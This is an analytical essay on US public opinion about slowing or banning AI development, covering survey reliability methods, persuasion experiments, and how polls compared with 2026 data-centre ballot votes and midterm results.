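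A side effect of the environmental experiment points towards pseudo-opinions. After reading any of the texts, people rated themselves about four or five points out of 100 lower on how informed they were about AI and the environment. Apparently, a single paragraph made some of them realise that they had known less than they thought.

If people change their answers after a message, that doesn't prove they had no opinion before it. Someone who has thought about AI for years may not have known how much electricity it uses, and should give that fact some weight. Better evidence that people had no opinion would be a large change among those who knew little about AI, followed by a return to their original answers.

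*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend, so the size of the change is weak evidence about the general public.

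The best evidence on whether effects last comes from other political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to an AI model that tried to persuade them of a position. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If effects on opinions about AI regulation fade at a similar rate, the risk article's effect of 0.21 would shrink to less than 0.1 within a month. An effect that shrinks this much but does not disappear fits Zaller and Feldman's theory quite well, since people forget most of what they read but keep some of it among their considerations.

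Survey experiments probably also exaggerate how much people's views change outside surveys, because participants read one text closely and answer straight afterwards. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI system argued for one side on universal basic income over eight weeks and barely changed people's views.

### A recommendation after a briefing

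In February 2024 the Program for Public Consultation gave 3,610 registered voters a long questionnaire on AI. It began with a briefing that described what AI does, its benefits and the main worries about it, and noted that some experts think these worries are exaggerated. For most proposals, voters then read a description and rated how convincing they found arguments for and against. After seeing the proposal again, they rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

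The two international proposals were the treaty against lethal autonomous weapons and a treaty on "large-scale AI programs", which about two-thirds of the sample judged. Members of the second treaty would agree on rules to ensure that humans could always shut such systems down, and an international agency would inspect their AI projects. Countries outside the treaty would be pressured to accept inspections too.

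| Proposal | Best argument for: convincing | Best argument against: convincing | Favour, all voters | Favour, Republicans | Favour, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release for AI that makes important decisions | 87% | 66% | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| A federal agency for AI | 85% | 61% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 89% | 60% | 81% | 77% | 85% |
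| Treaty and inspection agency for large-scale AI | 85% | 58% | 77% | 71% | 84% |

These answers are about the closest AI polling comes to showing mixed considerations directly. On the large-scale AI treaty, voters read one argument that AI problems cross borders and another that a global agency would violate national sovereignty and abuse its power. At least 43% found both convincing (85 + 58 − 100). At least 35% of all voters found the argument against the treaty convincing and favoured the treaty anyway. The argument against came last, so these voters evidently did not just repeat the last thing they had read.

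Some of the support was lukewarm. While 77% favoured the large-scale AI treaty, only 67% rated it above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable". About one voter in ten therefore favoured a treaty they found no better than tolerable, and might easily answer differently next time.

The survey shows that a large majority can hear a serious objection to an AI treaty and still support it, which random answers would not produce. It can't show whether the briefing created that majority, because nobody judged the treaty before reading about it and no comparison group answered without seeing the arguments. By the time voters reached the treaty, the last proposal in the questionnaire, they had read about biased loan decisions and wrongful fraud accusations, and about half of them had also read about weapons that might fire on civilians. All of them had just read that more than half of AI experts in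 one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. To separate the briefing's effect from earlier opinions, the researchers could have asked a random half of the sample about the treaty at the beginning and again at the end.

The Program has since asked about AI regulation in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In July 2026 the newsletter Opinion Today (2026) carried the Program's announcement that large majorities in both parties supported a set of proposals. The researchers could interview some of the same people again a few months later, without a briefing, to find out how much of their considered opinion remains once they have forgotten the arguments.

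## Can one question stand for the whole attitude?

A pollster who asks about slowing AI only once can't tell how much of the result is random error. Libby Jenke and Gary King, two political scientists, measured such error by asking people the same two-answer question twice within one survey, a few unrelated questions apart. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* (2026), which describes results from 53 surveys, reports that an average of 23% changed their answer. Nothing relevant could have happened in those few minutes. The researchers also tried better wordings in four experiments, but the share who switched hardly changed.

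The surveys were not about AI, but the 23% gives an idea of what random error can do to a percentage. Suppose everyone has a settled view but gives the wrong answer with probability e. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which comes to 23% if e is about 13%. If 77% of people really want AI slowed, the share who say so will be

0.77 × 0.87 + 0.23 × 0.13 = 0.70

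or 70%. The errors don't cancel out, because the majority has more people in it who can slip. Random error of this kind makes a large majority look smaller than it is, whereas a one-sided wording can push the result either way.

### What more questions add

Researchers can reduce random error by asking several questions on the same subject and averaging each person's answers. If one question has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k questions:

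reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula assumes that the added questions are as good as the first and that their errors are unrelated. With r at 0.53, a realistic value for a statement about slowing AI, it gives these results:

| Questions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The second and third questions add far more to a scale than the ninth and tenth, but long scales can still change conclusions about what the public thinks. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same broad issue and found that Americans' positions were much more stable over time than their answers to single questions. Some of the instability that Converse attributed to non-attitudes may therefore have come from measuring each issue with a single question.

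Asking several questions also lets researchers check whether the answers are correlated. They usually do this with Cronbach's alpha, which they calculate from the correlations between the questions and treat as an estimate of how reliable the average answer is. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.7. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, a scale labelled "trust powers" had an alpha of 0.78 in Spain but only 0.30 in China. The Chinese answers were so weakly correlated that their average means very little. If the researchers had asked only one trust question, the Chinese result would have looked as reliable as the Spanish one. Their scale for the risks of AI had an alpha above 0.7 in every country, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82.

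A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale is valid, however. Three near-copies of one statement would have an alpha close to 1, but they would all share any fault in its wording. Adding questions reduces wording bias only if the questions bias answers in different directions.

### Slowing and banning as separate scales

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 AIMS supplement to build one scale of support for slowing AI and another for banning advanced AI. Each scale averages responses to three statements, scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They seem to have scored "no opinion" as 4, since their models include 1,098 of the 1,099 respondents.

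| Scale | Statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | supports public campaigns to slow AI development | 4.88 |
| Slowing | supports government regulation that slows it | 4.90 |
| Slowing | opposes government regulation that slows it | 3.40, or 4.60 when reversed |
| Banning | supports a ban on AI smarter than humans | 4.66 |
| Banning | supports a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI | 4.64 |
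| Banning | supports a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 4.82 |

The alphas were 0.77 for the slowing scale and 0.79 for the banning scale, which is acceptable for scales this short. Applied in reverse, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.53 for a typical single statement on slowing and 0.56 for one on banning.

The slowing scale is narrow, since two of its three statements concern the same regulation. But its reversed statement partly offsets the effect of people agreeing with everything, so somebody who strongly agrees with all six statements scores 7 on banning but only 5 on slowing. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used a different set of three statements on banning advanced AI, including one on AI-enhanced humans, and reports an alpha of 0.90. This alpha may mean the statements were better, or only that people saw less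 difference between them.

The two scales in Bullock and colleagues' study correlated at 0.64. This understates how closely the attitudes are related, because random error weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability)

Dividing 0.64 by √(0.77 × 0.79) gives a true correlation of about 0.82. If the survey had included only one statement on slowing and one on banning, the expected correlation would have been 0.82 × √(0.53 × 0.56), or about 0.45. An analyst could then easily have concluded that attitudes to slowing and banning were largely separate.

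Bullock and colleagues cite 0.90 as the correlation at which two scales become indistinguishable, and they apply it to their measures of trust without correcting for measurement error. But under the attenuation formula, scales with alphas of 0.77 and 0.79 can't correlate above 0.78 even if they measure the same thing. The corrected correlation of 0.82 is the better figure to compare with 0.90, and it is slightly below that level. It may also be a little too high, since people answered all six statements in the same format and a habit of agreeing would make some of their answers more alike.

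### How trust and perceived risk predict support

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how trust and perceived risk predict each scale. Each figure in the table is the change in support, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others, including age, sex, education and politics, stay the same. Perceived risk combines four statements about AI causing human extinction or harming the respondent, the country or future generations.

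| Predictor | Slowing, without risk | Banning, without risk | Slowing, with risk | Banning, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government on AI | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | not included | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for both slowing and banning. Adding it to the model raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowing and from 20% to 46% for banning. All the answers come from one survey, so they can't show whether fear of AI leads people to support restrictions or whether people who already want restrictions are more willing to agree that AI is dangerous.

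Among people with equal trust in AI companies and technologies, those who trust government more tend to support restrictions more. Without that adjustment, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing (−0.05) or banning (−0.01). People who trust governments on AI also tend to trust the companies and the technology, and those kinds of trust go with less support for restrictions.

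When Bullock and colleagues replaced their three-part measure of government trust with the one question that mentions trust, its coefficient for slowing fell from 0.16 to 0.08 in the full model. Some of this drop is expected because a single question is a less reliable measure. But the other two parts are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and a person can believe that without trusting them. The longer measure may therefore predict support better because it covers something other than trust. It is also harder to interpret, as combined measures usually are.

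For most purposes, support for slowing and support for banning look like one general wish to restrain AI, plus some views specific to each policy. A true correlation of 0.82 means that the two share about two-thirds of their variation. Perceived risk matters more for banning. Trust in companies goes with less support for slowing but, once risk is in the model, not with less support for banning. Judging by the published t-statistics, both of these differences in the table are too large to be chance. A researcher could reasonably combine the two scales to learn which groups are most cautious about AI, but should keep them separate to learn what people would accept from a government.

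### One question asked for years

Jones has instead asked a single question repeatedly. He based it on an item from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, whose wording appears in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019): "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?" In that survey, 41% of respondents supported development and 22% opposed it.

From 2020 to 2022, Jones asked Americans a similar question every week, with answers from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). In 82 weeks, the average never fell below the midpoint of 4. In April 2022 it was 4.48, with a 95% interval from 4.12 to 4.83.

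In April 2024 he began the daily survey, which uses a scale from −3 to +3. The average rose by about 0.4 points a year until 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by about one point a year. It fell faster among younger people. Republicans, who had been less supportive than Democrats, overtook them in December 2024.

For the last 30 days of May 2026, the average was +0.46, about halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree". Jones gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.51, but this is too narrow for 330 answers. His comparison of men and women implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 within each group, which gives a margin of about 0.18 either way. Support was therefore still clearly positive, but clearly lower than the 0.99 of spring 2024.

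Jones predicted that it would reach +0.01 in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027. If it kept falling by a point a year, it would cross zero in about November. A straight line through the whole series, which ignores the turning point, would put it near +0.3 in December. Anyone can check these projections against his public dashboard, which adds new answers every day.

The two series may not be comparable because their questions are worded differently. The weekly question mentioned opposition as well as support, whereas the daily one asks for agreement with a favourable statement, which would attract people who tend to agree. The April 2022 average was 0.48 above its midpoint and the May 2026 average was 0.46 above, but this near-match could be a coincidence of wording rather than a sign that support has returned to where it was before ChatGPT.

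### Supporting development and wanting it slower

Jones's average was still positive when Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. These results are compatible because a person can want AI to keep improving and also want companies to develop it more slowly. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters supported "slow, heavily regulated development", which combines the two. CBS News similarly found a preference for slowing development over stopping it.

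Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked both kinds of question in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults. On seven-point scales, people rated their support for further AI development and their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. Taken literally, that condition would halt new releases more or less for good, since nobody can foresee every problem. Yet after adjusting for use of AI tools, trust in science and other traits, each extra point of agreement was associated with only 0.07 points less support for development, or about 0.4 points between people at opposite ends of the scale.

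Both questions are single items, so random error explains some of this weakness. If the statement about scientists had a reliability of 0.53, the corrected figure would be roughly 0.13 per point, which is still a weak relationship. Palm and colleagues found a much stronger one, 0.38 per point, for a statement about giving Silicon Valley freedom to innovate. Support for development seems to be more closely related to trust in the people developing AI than to indifference to the risks.

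Jones goes too far when he concludes that rapid progress since 2024 has not yet led to "a desire to pause AI development", because he didn't ask about a pause. In summer 2025, when average support for development was a little above 1 on his trend lines, 67% favoured the temporary pause in Verasight's poll. The samples and formats differ, and Verasight's preamble may have raised that figure, but a question about development can't replace one about a pause, even if it is asked repeatedly.

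### When one question is enough

Single questions are cheap and quick to ask. Jones pays 30 cents per respondent, plus a fee of about a third of that, so a day's sample of 11 costs $4.39, and the survey takes about two minutes. People may answer more carelessly as they work through a questionnaire as long as the AIMS supplement.

A single question can also be easier to understand than a scale. Few readers would know how to interpret an average of 4.79 for "slowdown support". If Congress is about to vote on a bill, a fair question about that bill is more useful than an average over six related proposals.

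A single question works best for tracking change. If its wording raises support by eight points in both years, subtracting one result from the other removes that effect. Random error still shrinks the difference. If 13% of people mistakenly give the opposite answer each time, a real rise of ten points would still appear as a rise, but of only about seven points. Gallup could therefore use a repeated question to report that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

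The same applies to changes within groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about local data centres in the same words in both of its surveys. Opposition rose from 41% to 57% among people aged 65 or over and from 58% to 70% among those under 30. Even if the wording affected the totals, older people's views evidently changed a lot in a few months. Such a comparison fails if the pollster changes the answer options or the preceding questions, or if people start to picture a different technology when they hear "AI".

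An estimate of support based on one question includes all of the bias from that question's wording. The problem is worse when ranking policies, because the questions being compared can have different biases that don't cancel. In the AIMS data, the statement supporting regulation that slows AI averaged 4.90, higher than any of the three bans. The reversed statement about the same regulation gives 4.60, slightly lower than all three. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could have reported that slowing AI was more popular than a ban or that it was no more popular, depending on which one they asked.

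Jenke and King recommend asking the most important question twice, which measures random error but repeats any bias in the wording. If pollsters have room for only one extra question, a differently worded one would usually be more useful for a headline about how many people want AI slowed, because it gives readers some idea of how much the result depends on the wording.

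## Does stated support predict priorities, votes or action?

One person who favours a pause in AI development might choose a candidate on that basis, while another might never think about AI again after the interview. Researchers can test whether such answers predict behaviour, known as their criterion validity, by comparing them with votes, donations, petition signatures or letters to representatives.

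Attitudes generally predict behaviour only moderately well. A 1995 review of 88 studies by the psychologist Stephen Kraus found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and what they later did, so attitudes accounted for about 14% of the variation in behaviour. Attitudes predict behaviour much better when the survey question asks about that specific behaviour. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about birth control and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with use of the pill, but attitudes to using the pill in the next two years correlated at 0.57. Answers to a question about the pace of AI development should therefore predict little about a vote on a particular AI bill, even if people answer sincerely.

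Votes are also hard to match with individual answers because the ballot is secret. Researchers can check public records to see whether a respondent voted, but not how. The evidence on AI therefore consists mostly of comparisons between survey totals and vote totals.

### Direction, strength and priority

An opinion has a direction (for or against), a strength (how firmly the person holds it) and a priority (how much it matters to them compared with other issues). Headlines usually report only the direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 31% of adults strongly opposed new data centres in their area. That figure measures direction and strength but not priority, since someone can strongly oppose a data centre and still vote entirely on the price of groceries.

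Elsey and Moss tried to measure something closer to priority in April 2023. YouGov had just asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, but Elsey and Moss pointed out that "concerned" could mean thinking this was likely, thinking it would be terrible if it happened, or feeling anxious about it. They instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. They estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all, 21% a fair amount and fewer than 10% a lot.

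In the same survey, 51% of adults supported a six-month pause and 72% worried little or not at all about AI. At least 23% of adults (51 + 72 − 100) therefore did both, and they made up at least 45% of the pause's supporters. Even so, people who worried more were more likely to support a pause.

Daily worry is a demanding standard, since most people support fire regulations without worrying about fire every day. The 72% figure is also more than three years old and doesn't describe current opinion.

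### Where AI ranked in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 AI had become a campaign issue, mostly because of data centres. Its rank among voters' concerns depended heavily on the question asked.

When people could name only one issue, hardly anyone named AI. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts, 1% said AI should be Congress's top priority. In an October NBC News poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. The economy came first in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), chosen by about 4 in 10 voters.

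The results were very different when pollsters asked about AI directly. In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), the pollster Alex Lundry compared several of these questions after the election. He reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

| Poll (2026) | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | top priority for Congress | 1% AI |
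| NBC News, October | most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| TrueDot, October | most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres |
| AP Voter Poll, November | importance to their vote | about 25% called AI data centres "crucial" |
| NBC exit poll, November | importance to their vote for Congress | 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor |

A split-ballot experiment suggests that the direct questions overstate how much data centres influenced votes. The polling firm TrueDot ran the experiment, which OpenAI paid for, among 1,952 registered voters just before the election. TrueDot asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half,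 33% said yes. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points before weighting, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap. OpenAI's interest in the result may have affected the decision to publish it, but random assignment still makes the comparison a fair test of the two wordings.

Questions that allow only one answer have the opposite fault, because they count a voter whose second most important issue is AI the same as one who doesn't care about it. Reason also argues that many people dislike data centres because of electricity prices, and would have named the cost of living as their top issue. If so, the 3% leaves out some anger about data centres, but much of that anger has little to do with AI. Lundry reports that when TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI.

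The direct questions don't show that AI was among voters' main concerns either. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living.

Even 3% of voters can matter in a close race. If the issue moves them from an even split between two candidates to an 80–20 split, the margin shifts by 0.03 × 60, or 1.8 percentage points.

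In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

### Forty-seven votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. Lundry counted 47 measures and found that the side in favour of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 41 measures and 40 wins for that side. The totals may differ partly because Lundry and Ballotpedia counted moratoriums in Maine differently.

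| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Bond requirement for data centres that seek a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

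In 13 of the 47 measures, a "yes" vote would have allowed or helped a data centre, and "no" won every time. In the other 34, a "yes" vote meant more restriction, and "yes" won 33 times. The two kinds of measure work much like a pair of opposite statements in a survey, and the results rule out a general tendency to say yes, or to say no, as their main explanation.

What a ballot measure would do seems to have mattered more than whether its text named data centres. Lundry concludes that naming them mattered, because the side favouring restrictions averaged 76% of the vote when the text used the words and 64% when it did not. But the nine measures without the words include all five procedural ones. If those five averaged 51%, the other four must have averaged about 80% ((9 × 64 − 5 × 51) / 4). Those were probably the four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters knew what the land was for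 and about 80% of them rejected each one.

The votes on procedural rules may be the best guide to how people would vote on AI regulation, because many proposals for regulating AI are also procedures, such as safety reviews and licences. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where the restricting side lost, about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. In Grove City, Ohio, a requirement for public votes on large developments passed with only 55%. Polls usually find large majorities for procedural rules on AI. The five local votes make it plausible that these majorities would shrink in an actual vote, but they are too few to show it.

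Annenberg's spring survey came close to predicting the result if neutral answers are excluded. It found that 49% opposed a local data centre, 21% supported one and 30% were neutral, so 70% of those who took a side were opposed, compared with the 73% of votes for restriction. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, an October poll by Bowling Green State University found 71% in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

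These figures agree more closely than one might expect, but the towns that voted were not a random sample. Places with organised opponents are more likely to hold a vote, and in Wilmington residents had collected signatures to force one. National polls also differ. Exit polls by NBC and CBS found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, while Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a much lower figure later that month.

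Some of these opinions may also be weakly held. According to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, many respondents in a Politico poll said they knew little about data centers, and many would accept one nearby even if it raised their electricity bills slightly.

### No vote yet on slowing AI

None of these measures was about slowing AI development. A company that can't build a data centre in Wilmington can build one elsewhere, and a voter can reject a data centre because of noise while hoping for faster progress in AI. Some of Maine's moratoriums lasted six months, like the pause that YouGov asked about in 2023, but they halted construction in a town, not AI research. No public vote has so far been held on slowing, pausing or banning AI development, or on an international agreement on it.

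California came closest to holding a ballot vote on regulating AI. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* describes proposals that could have been the first such votes in the country. The one most relevant to slowing AI, described in Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, would have created a state commission with the power to license AI capabilities and block companies from expanding them, but it lapsed before the election.

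A failed ballot initiative is weak evidence about public opinion, since sponsors need hundreds of thousands of signatures and usually pay people to collect them. A successful petition is weak evidence of commitment, because signing takes almost no effort. Donating takes more commitment, but the total raised depends mainly on a few rich donors, so the number of donors is the better measure. Writing to a representative takes time and may show commitment, though advocacy groups often supply the text. Pollsters could measure commitment within a survey by letting respondents give part of their payment to a group for or against slowing AI.

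### What candidate choice can show

Some candidates campaigned against data centres and won. Lundry mentions Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat by about five points after his advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa was elected governor after promising to halt approvals of new data centres.

These wins are weak evidence that the issue decided votes, because 2026 was a good year for Democrats generally. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that most candidates had turned against data centres by then, which left Democrats little chance to stand out. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertising.

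Party loyalty also outweighs most single issues. Lundry reports that 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their community. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans who opposed one still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Looking only at their votes would wrongly suggest that they had no objection.

Many voters had no clear choice between the parties on AI policy in general. Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed* reports that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party's approach to AI. In the Annenberg survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done about as well as President Trump on AI regulation, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. People who want AI slowed can't express that through their choice of party if they see no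 difference between the parties on AI.

### Why issue polls and referendums disagree

Polls on other issues have sometimes badly overstated support in a later vote. National polls regularly find that more than 80% of Americans support background checks on all gun sales. In 2016 ballot measures, Nevada approved such checks with just over 50% of the vote, and Maine rejected them with about 48% in favour. Differences between these states and the country as a whole are unlikely to fully explain a gap of 30 points or more.

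The gap is sometimes smaller. In 2019 Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans supported a minimum wage of $15 an hour, and in 2020 61% of Florida voters approved one. People can easily picture the effects of a minimum wage, whereas a law on gun sales has details that its opponents can attack.

Campaigns are one reason for the difference. A pollster usually describes the proposal in a sentence or two, but opponents have months to find its weakest clause and run ads about it. Supporters campaign too, but they have to defend the whole text against opponents who need to raise only one serious doubt.

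Voters who remain unsure also tend to prefer the status quo. In the United States, voters have approved only about 40% of statewide citizens' initiatives since 1904, and in Switzerland about one in ten national initiatives has passed. AIPI's item on shared international safety standards drew 55% support. If everyone who was unsure voted no, the proposal would still pass, but opponents could defeat it by winning over one supporter in ten.

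A preference for the status quo could help either side in a vote on slowing AI. Cautious voters might reject a pause because it would be a new policy, or support it because it would be meant to prevent rapid change. In the data centre votes, this preference probably increased the vote for restriction, because voters were used to their town not having a data centre.

A poll of all adults may find more support for slowing AI than a vote would, because young people vote less than older people and are more worried about AI. Fewer than half of eligible Americans voted in the 2022 midterms. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than those aged 60 or over in the AP-NORC survey.

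### The comparison with factory farming

Sceptics of campaigning for an AI pause often point to polls on animal farming. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, which later ran the AIMS survey, found that 49% of US adults agreed with a ban on factory farming and 47% with a ban on slaughterhouses. Only about 5% of Americans call themselves vegetarian or vegan, so most of these supporters ate meat.

Researchers at Oklahoma State University repeated the slaughterhouse question and again found about 47% in favour. The result was therefore reliable, but probably not valid as a measure of support for an actual ban. When Rethink Priorities replicated the institute's questions, support was close to 15%.

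Such bans have also mostly failed when put to a vote. In November 2024, about 64% of voters in Denver rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, and about 85% in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms. Berkeley, also in California, approved a ban on factory farms with about 60% of the vote, but the city had no such farms. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming. Rules that leave meat on sale have received much more support. California approved minimum space requirements for farm animals in 2018 with 63% of the vote, and Massachusetts approved similar rules in 2016 with 78%.

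These results are a reason to doubt that the 63% agreement with a ban on smarter-than-human AI in the 2023 AIMS supplement would become 63% of the vote. But there are two reasons to expect a smaller drop for AI. A ban on slaughterhouses would take away something most supporters buy every week, whereas a pause on more powerful AI would let people keep the chatbots they already use. People may also feel more social pressure to condemn factory farming than to hold a particular view on AI.

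Elsey and Moss looked for signs of social pressure in answers to a related question, whether AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. They asked people what percentage of others thought so, because people who hide an embarrassing view may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. If anything, this suggests that people slightly understated their fears, though they may have misjudged what others think.

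The data centre votes fit the argument about what people would personally have to give up. Large majorities voted to keep a data centre out of their town, and most voters gave up little by doing so. But people could lose more from a serious slowdown than they expect. In Annenberg's spring survey, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and some of them would miss the better versions. Many Americans also own shares in AI companies through their retirement savings. Williams notes that several AI and data centre stocks fell after the November election, when investors expected more government oversight. Opponents of a pause would surely bring up losses like these in a campaign, but most poll questions on slowing AI leave them out.

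### Can an attitude matter if it predicts nothing?

All these tests may miss some of the influence of public opinion, which can affect policy even if nobody votes on it or writes a letter. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key described "latent opinion", the views that people would form or act on if a politician gave them a reason to. Legislators may avoid a position because they fear that a future opponent will use it against them, even if voters aren't thinking about it yet. Opinion on data centres changed from latent to active quickly. The subject was a practical non-issue as late as 2025, according to Reason, and a year later it was in Senate advertisements.

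A law that slowed AI would also require little action from most citizens. Legislators who already wanted such a law might need to know only that voters would not punish them for it, and the direction of opinion could be enough to show that. If AI companies lobbied hard against the law, however, legislators would have more reason to consider how many voters cared enough to notice how their legislators voted, which a poll showing 70% support does not measure.

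There is also a democratic argument for taking weak preferences seriously. People who work long hours or live in a safe seat may have firm views on AI but no useful way to act on them. Votes also depend on wording and turnout. The procedural measures got far less support than the bans, and in Harwood a few hundred people decided the result. So when a poll and a vote disagree, the vote may be the one that misrepresents what people want.
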